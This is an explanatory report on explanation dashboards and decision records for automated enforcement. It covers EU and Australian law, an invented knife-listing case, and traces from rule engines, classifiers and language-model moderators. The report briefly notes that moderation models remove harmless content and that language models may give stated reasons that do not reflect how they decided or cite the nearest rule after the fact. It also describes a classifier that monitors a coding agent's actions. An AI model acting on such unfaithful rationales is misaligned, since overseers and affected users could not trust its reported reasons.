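# Explanation dashboards for automated rule enforcement: what they must show and how they are tested

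## What rule-based AI enforcement is, and who has to check it

In rule-based AI enforcement, an automated system applies written rules to individual cases and restricts, penalises or blocks something when a case appears to break a rule. Social media companies use it to remove posts and suspend accounts, welfare agencies use it to stop payments, and businesses that run AI agents (language models that act through other software) use it to block some of the actions the agents attempt. Each such restriction, penalty or block is an enforcement decision. The affected person is the one whose content, account, money or action the decision restricts. The triggering rule is the exact clause the decision is based on, in the version the system applied.

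An explanation dashboard is a screen or notice that sets out an enforcement decision so that somebody can check it. The term covers both a moderator's review page and the message a seller receives after a removal. Both draw on the decision record, which is everything the operator stored about the decision. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary without reasons. Abiri cites procedural justice research in which people accepted even unfavourable decisions more readily when they got reasons they could understand.

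### Three kinds of system

In the simplest kind of enforcement system, a developer codes the written rule as a set of conditions, and a program carries out the consequences. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which dates from 2018, largely works like this. It covers job seekers on income support, who must search for jobs, attend appointments and meet other obligations. Those who miss obligations get demerits, and enough demerits lead to penalties, the third of which is cancellation of the payment. An officer at the agency Services Australia judges whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer records that there was none, the software cancels the payment immediately.

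In April 2022 the Australian Parliament amended the law governing that last step, replacing "must" with "may". Officers now had to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) records that the agencies responsible did not change the software, and that officers never began considering those circumstances. The system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people before the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024. It automatically cancelled the payments of another 45 people after the pause.

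Coded rules also govern AI agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a service that intercepts each request an agent makes to an outside tool and checks it before allowing or denying access. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can write a rule in ordinary language, and the service converts it into Cedar, a formal policy language. A sample rule in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* permits an agent with the refund role to process refunds below 200.

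To build a classifier, people sort thousands of examples into a policy's categories, and engineers train a model to reproduce the sorting. The model returns a label or a score for each category. It never receives the text of the rule, so when the policy changes, it keeps using the old categories until somebody retrains or adjusts it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* that the social network Bluesky uses classifiers from a supplier called Hive for six of its nine main moderation labels, including nudity, graphic media and self-harm. Human moderators assign the other three (rude, intolerance and threat). The researchers labelled 1,000 random posts by hand and found that 2.7% broke Bluesky's policy, while Bluesky's combined service had flagged 0.6%.

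The newest kind is a language model that receives the written policy along with the case. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the arrangement in a compact form. The operator joins a task instruction $\mathcal{I}$, the policy $\mathcal{P}$ and the content $\mathcal{C}$ into one prompt:

$$q = \operatorname{concat}(\mathcal{I}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{C})$$

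The model then returns a label (violation or not), a probability for that label, and a passage of reasoning. The operator acts if the probability of a violation, $P_\theta(y = 1 \mid q)$, meets a threshold $\tau$. One example is OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard, which *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) discusses. A developer supplies the policy, and the model produces a label with an explanation.

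Changing the rule in such a system only requires editing the text of $\mathcal{P}$, but nothing in the formula depends on whether $\mathcal{P}$ is the policy currently in force, so an outdated text is easy to leave in place. The wording also affects outcomes. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models Bluesky's detailed rules as well as its label descriptions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) notes that no policy in natural language can anticipate every edge case, so even with a current text, the model has to resolve ambiguity when it decides.

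Companies have moved quickly toward this design. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) reports a test that Google researchers ran on a live review queue. One prompt containing all of the queue's policies, more than 20, caught 95.1% of the violating content and let Google automate 41.5% of the queue. By June 2026, Meta had handed about half of its human review requests to language models, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In Meta's own tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people, but employees told the newspaper that the models still remove harmless content.

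Many systems mix the kinds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each of a coding agent's actions before the action runs and blocks those it rates as risky. According to Anthropic's documentation, fixed deny rules apply before the classifier runs. If the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the system eventually asks the user for permission, and the user must then judge whether the block was right.

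### One decision from detection to appeal

In this invented example, on 5 October an online marketplace's language model removes a listing for a chef's knife with a 20 cm blade. It applies version 6 of weapons rule 4.2, which bans blades over 15 cm. The removal follows correctly from version 6, but it is wrong because version 7, which exempts kitchen knives, has been in force since 1 October.

In the detection stage, an automated scan flags the listing or another user reports it. In the rule match, the model compares the listing with rule 4.2 and finds that 20 cm exceeds the 15 cm limit. The operator then chooses the sanction. Thomas and colleagues call the answer to the policy question a "verdict" and the action that follows an "escalation", since an operator can respond to the same verdict in different ways. In the invented case, the marketplace takes the listing down.

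The seller then receives a notice. European Union law requires hosting services to send a specific kind, called a statement of reasons. Some companies also use software to answer the questions that follow. Meta's AI support assistant answers users' questions about why their content disappeared and how to appeal, as San Jose Inside reported in *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*.

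The last stage is the appeal. People still decide some appeals even where machines make most first decisions. Meta is keeping human staff for critical cases such as appeals against disabled accounts, Mediafax reported in *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*. Thomas and colleagues advise operators never to send an appeal back to the language model that made the original decision. That is sensible, but it would not help the invented seller, because another model would uphold the removal if its prompt still contained version 6, and so would a person with version 6 on the screen.

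### Who uses the displays

The affected person has to decide whether to appeal and on what grounds. The seller in the invented example knows the knife better than anyone at the marketplace, but has probably never read rule 4.2 and cannot inspect the model. The seller is not paid for this work and makes no sales on the days it takes.

A reviewer, such as a moderator or a caseworker, is paid or appointed to decide whether a decision stands. Thomas and colleagues put a moderator's time at seconds to minutes per item, excluding the wait in the queue. Moderators know the policy only up to a point, since policies can be long and their clauses change. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. Moderators also depend on the screen for context. When the Google team rechecked a sample of comments without the surrounding conversation, they could not settle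 15% of those that trained raters had cleared.

Outside appeal bodies hear disputes after the operator's own review has ended. The best known is Meta's Oversight Board, which is court-like and publishes reasoned opinions. Its members decide whether a removal was right under the rules, and they can question the rules themselves. They are practised in reading rules and can spend far more time on a case than a moderator could, but at first they know only what is in the record and what the parties tell them.

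An auditor or regulator is usually less concerned with one case than with whether decisions of that type comply with the law or the operator's own policy. The work takes months. The Australian investigation began on 4 February 2025, according to the *Ombudsman update on investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), and the first report came out that August. Investigators know the law well but have to learn the system from the agencies that run it.

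The rule's owner is the team that writes and maintains it, which in AWS's product can be a security, compliance or operations team. The owner has to decide whether the system applies the current version of the rule, and can take as long as the rule is in force to do so. The owner knows the rule's text best but may not understand the software, as the Australian case showed. The department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. Quality assurance at both agencies also missed the error.

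### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation describes how a decision was made, while a justification gives the grounds on which it ought to stand. In enforcement, those grounds are a valid rule that covers the facts. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) uses this distinction to specify what decision records must contain. Evidence shows how the decision came about, and the rule and the authority behind it show why the decision holds. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) similarly separate descriptive from normative explainability, drawing on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design. One interviewee remarked that a descriptive explanation does not establish that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit".

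The removal in the invented knife case has a good explanation but no justification. The blade measures 20 cm and rule 4.2 in version 6 bans blades over 15 cm, so the model labelled the listing a violation. All of that can be true, although a language model's stated reasons may not match what actually produced its label. Similarly, in the Australian cases, the software cancelled the payment because an officer recorded no reasonable excuse. That explanation was accurate, but the cancellation was still unlawful.

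Some explanations would even mislead the hypothetical seller. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have altered the outcome. In this case, the listing would have stayed up if the blade had been 15 cm or shorter. This is true of the model, but it encourages the seller to stock shorter knives when the right response is to appeal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the general point that an error can originate outside the model's internal logic.

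*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) reaches a stricter conclusion. It ranks the possible objections to an algorithmic decision in four levels:

- normative contestability, where the decision gets the actual answer wrong;
- epistemic contestability, where the decision misjudges what the available features warrant;
- "somewhere" contestability, where the decision on some nearby case is epistemically contestable;
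- local inaccuracies.

Explanations of a model, even combined with human intuition, support only "somewhere" contestability and objections to local inaccuracies. If the rule in force determines the right answer, the hypothetical seller has a normative objection. The proof is a dated copy of version 7, which is not information about the model.

Explanations still help people find the fault. A notice that said only "violates our weapons policy" would give the seller nothing to look up, but if it cites "rule 4.2, version 6", anyone who knows that version 7 exists can spot the mistake.

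### Verifying a decision and contesting it

Verifying a decision means using evidence beyond the system's own explanation to find out whether the decision was correct under the rule. In the invented knife example, a reviewer needs the listing, the text of rule 4.2 in force on 5 October, and the text the model applied. Comparing them side by side is quick. Reading the model's reasoning and finding it coherent does not verify the removal, because the reasoning would be just as coherent if the prompt had contained the wrong version of the rule.

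Contesting a decision means demanding, on stated grounds, that somebody review it and change it. This requires a ground, a channel, and a person with the power to reverse the outcome, but it does not require verifying the decision first. The invented seller could state a good ground, "this is a kitchen knife, not a weapon", without having heard of version 7. An auditor may verify hundreds of removals without contesting any. Verification can also end a dispute. One expert whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed valued explanations partly because people could then recognise an acceptable decision and would not appeal merely to cause delay.

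*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that users now have more trouble getting a wrongful removal fixed than they did before the shift to AI. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and points out that people can appeal. The two positions are compatible, because users can have the right to appeal even if their appeals don't often reach someone able to help.

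Schmude and colleagues also distinguish individual from collective contestation. If the invented seller wins, one listing goes back up, but the model still uses version 6. Every other seller whose listing for a long kitchen knife has been removed since 1 October has the same grounds for complaint, and most of them have no way of knowing it. Either somebody has to contest the pattern of removals, or the owner of the rule has to notice it.

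How much information each task needs is less clear. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) leaves open whether an explanation that helps a person decide to contest is also enough for the review that follows. Brandes proposes a test for the record behind the display: a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it can and cannot be relied on for, re-derive it or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it. A record can pass this test even if the decision was wrong, but not if it omits the rule, because the reader would then be unable to contest that rule.

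## What the display must contain

The minimum that EU law requires an operator to tell an affected person depends on the kind of decision. Removing a listing, refusing a phone contract and suspending a courier's account each fall mainly under a different law. None of these laws describes a screen, so designers must work out which facts to display.

### Removals and suspensions under the Digital Services Act

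Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons for certain restrictions. Under the final text, which the Council of the European Union published before signature, this duty applies when a service removes, hides or demotes content, stops payments, or suspends or ends a service or an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The duty begins no later than the restriction. It does not apply if the service has no electronic contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material, or if an authority ordered the removal.

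The statement must contain at least:

- the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether somebody reported the content or the service found it on its own initiative;
- where applicable, the use of automated means to detect the content or to take the decision;
- for allegedly illegal content, the legal ground and an explanation of why the content is illegal on that ground;
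- for a breach of the service's terms, the contractual ground and an explanation of why the content is incompatible with it;
- the ways to seek redress, in particular the service's own complaint system, an out-of-court dispute body and the courts.

Article 17 also requires the information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and to reasonably allow the user to make effective use of the available redress. A notice with a working appeal button but no stated ground would probably fail this standard, because the user would not know what to argue against.

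The duty covers every hosting service, including cloud storage and web hosting, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Online platforms must also send their statements to the public DSA Transparency Database. Separate articles of the Act regulate complaint systems and outside dispute bodies.

In the invented knife case, the marketplace could satisfy every item on this list by stating that it removed the listing, that its own scan found it, that a model made the decision, and that rule 4.2 bans blades over 15 cm. The list does not require the version of the rule or the date it took effect. The seller could argue that a superseded clause is not a contractual ground for removal, but only after discovering that the clause had changed.

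### Automated decisions about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. For years it was unclear how much information that meant, until the EU Court of Justice answered the question in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22).

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained the assessment properly, and the court enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

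The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that handing over an algorithm is not enough. According to a passage of the judgment quoted by datenschutz-notizen, the explanation must also take a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The words "actually applied" rule out a display that gives only a general account of how credit scoring works, however readable.

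The Court also suggested that the agency could tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. In a credit case, this can help a person discover that the agency had her income wrong. In the invented knife case, it would point the seller toward shorter blades instead of an appeal, so any display that includes such a comparison should state which version of the rule the comparison assumes.

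An operator cannot refuse an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The record may therefore need to hold details that the affected person's screen leaves out.

The GDPR right protects only natural persons, and the relevant provisions concern decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right is more likely to cover the suspension of a sole trader's whole account than the removal of one knife listing, which may well fall outside it.

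Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It could apply to a welfare agency's decisions, but not to the removal of a marketplace listing.

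The right in Article 86 already applies. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended *Article 113* makes no exception for that chapter, so the general application date of 2 August 2026 holds.

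It is less certain how useful Article 86 will be before December 2027, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, but an affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The text seems to allow both readings, so an operator designing a display now would be unwise to rely on the deployer's.

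The Platform Work Directive protects couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app. When an automated system takes or supports a decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also provide a contact person the worker can discuss the facts and reasons with. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account. EU member states have until 2 December 2026 to write these duties into national law.

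For those accounts, "a person reviewed this decision" would explain little, because the person may have only pressed a button. Brandes reports a similar concern in Cobbe's work on English public law, where a nominated decision-maker may need a way to show that they did not simply adopt the system's output. The display could show what material the person opened and what reasons they added.

### A contrast from Australia

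Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901 sets out what written reasons must contain when another Act requires a decision-maker to give them. As Brandes summarises the rule, the document must state what the decision-maker found on the important factual questions and point to the evidence for each finding. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires the facts but does not list the evidence as a separate item.

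In the invented knife case, an Australian-style statement would give a finding (the blade is 20 cm long) and its source (the seller's own description). That would help a seller who had mistyped the length, but here the facts are right, and the statement would not show that the rule is outdated.

A form that required findings on the person's circumstances, with the evidence for each, might have helped in the unlawful Australian welfare cancellations. Officers never considered those circumstances, so that section would have been empty in every case.

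Under US administrative law, courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but, in the Supreme Court's words, "may not provide new ones". An enforcement display can follow the same principle by drawing its reasons from a record made at the time of the decision. If a company generates an explanation only when somebody appeals, readers can't tell whether it gives the original reasons or a justification produced afterward.

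### Ten questions and the uses they serve

Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, argues that every decision record should answer ten questions. He bases them on the four uses in his test for decision records: explaining the decision, bounding it (establishing how far others can rely on it), re-deriving it and challenging it. The legal lists are based instead on what a legislature wants operators to disclose.

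We justify each of the ten questions by identifying which of the four uses would fail if a record answered only the other nine. If none would fail, the question is unnecessary.

1. **What was asserted, and by whom?** Without this, a reader does not know what the decision was about, and so cannot explain, re-derive or challenge it.
2. **Why was the claim not already settled?** The answer shows why anyone had to decide. It also records dissent and doubt, so without it a reader may rely on the result too firmly.
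3. **On what material was it decided?** A reader without the material cannot explain the result, repeat the decision or point to a mistake in the evidence.
4. **Who or what decided?** A decision with no named authority is only partly explained, and nobody can object that the wrong body took it.
5. **Under which rule, applied how?** The material does not lead to an outcome by itself. A reader needs the rule to explain the step, repeat it or attack it.
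6. **What status resulted, where, and for how long?** All four uses need this. If it is missing, a reader has no outcome to explain, no limits to apply, no result to compare with a repeat and no scope to dispute.
7. **What does the status not establish?** This guards against reading too much into a decision. A removal under a company's terms, for example, need not mean that the content was illegal.
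8. **What must stay true for the status to hold?** One of Brandes's examples is a policy version remaining current. Without such conditions, a reader cannot tell that a decision has lapsed, and loses a possible ground of challenge.
9. **Can the decision be re-derived, and what cannot be?** If a reviewer used judgement, the record should make that clear, so that nobody mistakes the judgement for a calculation.
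10. **On what grounds and where can it be challenged?** A person may have a good objection and still not know who will hear it.

The test gives reasonable grounds for thinking that each question is needed. It does not show that ten are enough, and Brandes does not claim to have proved that. The paper is one author's proposal, and he wrote the questions with his own earlier record format in mind. He ran no user study, so the paper does not show whether readers with all ten answers do better than readers with an ordinary notice. He also does not claim that a complete record satisfies any law.

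Brandes thinks a full record is warranted only where something was unsettled, and that an event log is enough otherwise. Brandes counts a claim as unsettled if it depends on a condition that may change. The version of a rule in force can change, so the knife case is unsettled by this definition, even though an operator might believe that comparing 20 cm with 15 cm settles it mechanically and keep only a log entry. The safer policy is to keep the full record for every enforcement decision, especially those the system treated as simple.

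Including a field for an answer does not guarantee that the answer will be given. Brandes tested this on a schema, a machine-readable template that software can use to check a record's structure. He reduced records to the minimum content the schema would accept, and they passed with all 19 answer fields blank. The five example records for his own format had a subtler fault. They came from a template and gave identical instructions for challenging a decision, although one concerned a disputed data label and another the admission of a software package.

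Software can find an empty field, but a person has to judge whether an answer is specific enough to use. Neither can tell from the record alone whether the answer is true. Brandes rewrote one invented record so that a divided decision appeared unanimous, and the false version passed all his checks. To catch the change, someone would have had to compare the record with a log that the decision-maker did not write.

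### Comparison with the Santa Clara Principles

Civil society groups and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard for content moderation, in 2018 and revised them in 2021. Under the Principles, a company that removes content or suspends an account should identify the content, cite the specific clause of its rules, tell the user how it detected the content, and describe how to appeal. Under the revised version, the company should also disclose when a state actor was involved.

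These requirements overlap with Brandes's questions about the assertion, the material, the decision-maker, the rule and the route of challenge. Article 17 covers the same points and also expressly requires the scope of the restriction and an explanation of why the content falls under the rule. The overlap between three texts with different origins is some reason to trust the shared points, although Brandes knew the EU format before he wrote his list.

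Neither the Principles nor Article 17 requires an operator to record why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction does not establish, which conditions it depends on, or whether anyone can re-derive it. Brandes's argument is the only support for including these four items. The public database that collects statements under the Digital Services Act has no field for the route of challenge, which Article 17 requires in the notice to the user. Brandes found that the free text of real entries rarely supplies the information that the database format leaves out.

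Unlike the other two lists, the Principles require that a notice remain accessible to users after the company suspends or closes their accounts. These users have the most to contest but cannot reach a dashboard behind a login, so the operator should also send the notice by email or some other lasting means.

### The knife case as a full record

The table gives the ten answers for the invented knife case, assuming the marketplace publishes its rules with version numbers and dates. The last column shows what the seller would learn from a notice with only the words "violates our weapons policy".

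| Question | Answer in the invented record | What the seller can check with it | With "violates our weapons policy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | The marketplace's automated scan flagged the chef's knife listing as a breach of weapons rule 4.2. | Whether the listing is theirs | The general subject, but not who raised it |
| Why was it not already settled? | The item is a kitchen tool, and version 6 makes no mention of kitchen tools. | Whether the marketplace noticed what the knife is for | Nothing |
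| On what material? | The listing's text, which gives a blade length of 20 cm | The length, by measuring the blade | Nothing |
| Who or what decided? | A language model; no person reviewed the decision. | Nothing directly, but the seller can ask for a person | Nothing |
| Under which rule, applied how? | Rule 4.2, version 6, bans blades over 15 cm; 20 cm exceeds the limit. | The clause and version, against the published rules | The policy as a whole, without the clause |
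| What status, where and how long? | Listing removed across the marketplace from 5 October, with no end date; account unaffected | Whether other listings are still up | Nothing about scope or duration |
| What does it not establish? | That the knife is illegal, or that the seller meant to break a rule | Nothing to check, but it limits what others may infer | Nothing; the seller may fear a legal problem |
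| What must stay true? | Version 6 must be the version in force, and the listing must be unchanged. | The version in force on 5 October, which was version 7 | Nothing |
| Can it be re-derived? | The length comparison can; the model's exact output may not repeat. | The comparison, by hand | Nothing |
| Where and on what grounds can it be challenged? | Through the appeal form, on grounds including a wrong measurement, a wrong version or an exemption | Whether the form works and accepts the ground | Nothing |

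A reader can find the mistake from the answers about the rule and the conditions. Working through the decision again would not reveal it, because anyone who applies version 6 to a 20 cm blade will also remove the listing.

Brandes gives an invented example in which re-deriving does work. A system classed a change to a clinical trial's registry entry as material, but the rule covered only changes made after enrolment began, and this one was made before. A reader who applies the stated rule to the listed evidence gets a different result and so finds the error. Re-derivation can catch a misapplied current rule but not an outdated rule that the system applied correctly.

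The software also has to get the version number of the rule the model received from the text in the model's prompt, and the version in force from the official rulebook. If it copies the first from the marketplace's current policy page, the record will name version 7 even though the model received version 6. An operator that stores both versions can compare them automatically and, if they differ, stop the removal before anyone needs a notice.

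### The first screen and what lies behind it

Few readers need all ten answers at once. Schmude and colleagues note that good explanations should adapt to the reader's expertise and aims, but that EU legal texts do not specify the details, including whether to explain a single decision or the whole system. The choices below are based on each kind of user's tasks and time limits.

For the affected person, the first screen should contain everything that Article 17 requires, because a legal duty to state something is poorly served by a link to it. This need not take much space. An invented notice for the knife seller could read:

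> We removed your listing "Chef's knife" from the whole marketplace on 5 October, with no end date. Weapons rule 4.2, version 6, bans blades over 15 cm. Your listing gives the blade length as 20 cm. Our software found the listing and decided to remove it; no person checked the decision. You can appeal to us free of charge within six months. You can also go to a certified dispute settlement body or a court.

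The notice is about 75 words long. The name of the rule should link to its official text, with the version in force and its start date at the top, because the seller would discover version 7 through that link. A second link can lead to the listing as the model received it, the limits of the decision and the account of what can be re-derived.

A moderator may have only seconds to check a case, so one view must show the listing with its context, the seller's objection, and the rule text the model applied next to the text in force on the day. The model's reasoning and probability score can go behind a link. They may help with a borderline case, but here they would only repeat version 6.

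Members of an outside appeal body have more time and less background. Their first screen can show all ten answers and the statements of both sides. The next level should contain the full history of the rule, earlier decisions on it, the original files and anything else the operator relied on.

An auditor should start with counts of decisions by rule and version rather than a single case, with the individual records available behind each count. In the invented case, a row showing removals under version 6 after 1 October would reveal the fault immediately, whereas a perfect notice to one seller would reveal it only if that seller looked. The rule's owner needs almost the same view, arranged by system, to see which software still uses the old text.

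Some differences between the screens depend on what each viewer is allowed to see. Article 17 allows the operator to name the person who reported the content only where strictly necessary, so the seller will usually not see that name even if the reviewer does. A regulator or court may also see material that the operator claims as a trade secret.

### Whether more detail confuses people

One objection to fuller notices is that people stop reading them or misunderstand them. The judgment in the Austrian credit case gives this objection some support. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, the Court held that neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the process is concise and intelligible enough. The Court objected to detail that the customer could not use, but it still required the agency to explain which data it had used and how.

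The removal test gives a similar result for the invented notice. Cutting "version 6" would remove the seller's only clue. Adding "the model was 97% confident" would not help, because the seller could neither check the figure nor base an appeal on it. A sensible rule for the first screen is to keep only details that change what the reader can check or do next. By that rule, the screen needs more than the four-word notice but less than a full printout of the record.

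There is some evidence that layout matters as well as quantity. Brandes cites a user study by Norval and colleagues in which the structure of a disclosure affected whether it achieved its purpose. The study concerned notices about personal data processing, not enforcement decisions, so it supports layering only indirectly.

The more serious problem with a long list may be its effect on the people who fill it in. In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation described the change as positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Each extra field gives staff another place to paste a stock phrase. An operator can reduce that risk by having software fill in whatever it can copy from the decision, such as the rule version, the measured length and the time,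 and by asking people to write only the parts that required their judgement.

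## Showing how the decision was reached

A decision trace is the part of the decision record that shows the steps from the input to the outcome. A program that applies coded rules can log each condition as it checks it. A classifier returns only scores, so engineers must estimate which parts of the input mattered. A language model can write out reasons in full sentences, which makes its trace the easiest to read, but those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

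### Coded rules

Building explanations into rule-based programs goes back to MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised doctors on infectious diseases. Its medical knowledge was written as if-then rules. Under Rule 9, for instance, if an organism was gram-negative (a laboratory staining result) and round, there was strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it was Neisseria.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program MYCIN kept track of its rules during a consultation. MYCIN started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and tried the rules that could settle it. If a rule needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal. MYCIN stored these goals in a "history tree", along with the questions it had asked the doctor, the rules it had tried, and why any of those rules had failed. In the chapter's example, Rule 9 failed at its first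 clause.

A doctor could move through MYCIN's tree of goals and rules with two commands, WHY and HOW. If the doctor typed WHY when MYCIN asked whether an infection was hospital-acquired, the program displayed Rule 37, with the three conditions it had already established and the one that the doctor's answer would settle. A second WHY moved up a level, to the goal that Rule 37 served. HOW moved down from a conclusion to its evidence. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had determined that the organism could live with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 27. When the doctor asked about the gram stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

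MYCIN could also answer why it had not reached some conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led there and reporting what had blocked them. This may be the most useful question for enforcement. Suppose a rule engine had handled the invented knife listing. HOW would correctly show that 20 cm exceeds 15 cm and that the 20 cm figure came from the seller's description, but this would not help. If the seller asked why the engine had not exempted a kitchen knife, it would answer that none of its rules contains such an exemption, and anyone who had read version 7 would know that something was wrong.

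A present-day equivalent is the log of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a policy engine that other software queries before it allows a request. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, each entry contains a decision ID, the policy queried, the input, the result, the time, and the revision of the policy bundle at the moment of evaluation. The sample entry records that the engine allowed a request to read the page "/salary/bob". An entry can also list the rules that evaluated successfully, normally only if the policy's writers gave those rules IDs.

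The log format does not list the rules that failed or the clause where each one failed. To answer a why-not question, someone has to rerun the policy on the stored input. The rerun may also need values the engine fetched during the decision, such as a reply from a web service. OPA can store these values too, but it drops them if they make the log entry too large to upload.

Administrators can also erase or overwrite sensitive fields in a log entry, which then lists the changed fields. Drop rules and rate limits, however, remove whole entries without leaving a record that anything is missing. An operator that uses such a log for enforcement should therefore exempt the entries for every restriction from both.

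### Classifiers

The trace of a classifier's decision must include the score, the threshold in force and the model version. A score explains very little without its threshold. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated loan company whose model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. The system approves applications below 20%, rejects those above 50%, and sends the rest to a loan officer. One applicant scored 35.4% and was therefore referred to a loan officer, but would have been rejected under a single cut-off at 30%.

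If a classifier had removed the invented knife listing with a weapons score of 0.93 against a threshold of 0.80, the seller would learn that the case was not borderline for the model, but not why. The classifier never received rule 4.2, so it could not have used the rule in its computation. If the screen displays that rule beside the score, somebody has attached it to the weapons category afterward. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, argues that models interpreting policies should tie their confidence to specific provisions. A single score for "weapons" is not tied to any specific provision.

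Many tools also highlight the passages that appear to have raised the score. Researchers test such highlights by erasing text. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), a paper on explaining emotion recognition, lists two standard measures. If $s(x)$ is the score for the full text $x$, and $r$ is the highlighted part, they can be written as:

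$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the highlighted words are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only those words are kept, and it should be close to zero. Suppose the invented classifier highlights "20 cm blade". If deleting the phrase lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.35, the highlight marks something the model used. If the score only falls to 0.90, it depended mainly on something else, perhaps the word "knife".

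Erasure has two weaknesses. A listing with words missing looks unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Also, a highlight shows where the evidence is but not how the model used it. The same three words would be highlighted whether the model had learned a 15 cm limit or reacted to any mention of a blade.

### Language models

A language model can return a cited clause, findings of fact, and a rationale that connects them. For the invented listing, these might be "rule 4.2, version 6", "blade length 20 cm, from the description", and "20 cm exceeds the 15 cm limit". Storing them in separate fields lets software check that the clause exists and that "20 cm" occurs in the listing, though checking whether the model chose the right clause takes more work. A reader can check whether the rationale follows from the clause and the facts, but can't tell just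 by reading it whether it describes how the model reached its decision.

*LPG* (2026) describes a guardrail, a model that screens content for another system, that produces its trace in stages. Before turning to the policy, the model commits to a hypothesis about what the user wants. It then picks out the relevant rules, assesses the content against each one, and gives a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". According to the paper, the stages are needed because models left to reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on ideas of safety from their training. Requiring a rule number lets a reviewer look up the rule, although the model could still decide based on those ideas and then cite the closest rule.

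Citations can also show a reviewer which clauses to compare when models disagree. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to justify their decisions on Bluesky posts with excerpts from a policy of 177 rules. When one model labelled a post rude and another considered it safe, the first more often cited the definition of rudeness, while the second cited the exceptions. But good citations and accurate facts do not guarantee a sound decision. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) reports tests in which models could partly identify the relevant evidence but often failed to combine it into a decision that the rules supported.

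Some decisions have no written rationale. The guardrail in *AdaGuard* (2026) can reason about every policy, about none, or only about those it predicts will be difficult. The last setting saves time and computing costs. Comparing 20 cm with 15 cm looks easy, so a model in this mode could remove the invented listing without writing any reasoning.

### Explanations from provenance records

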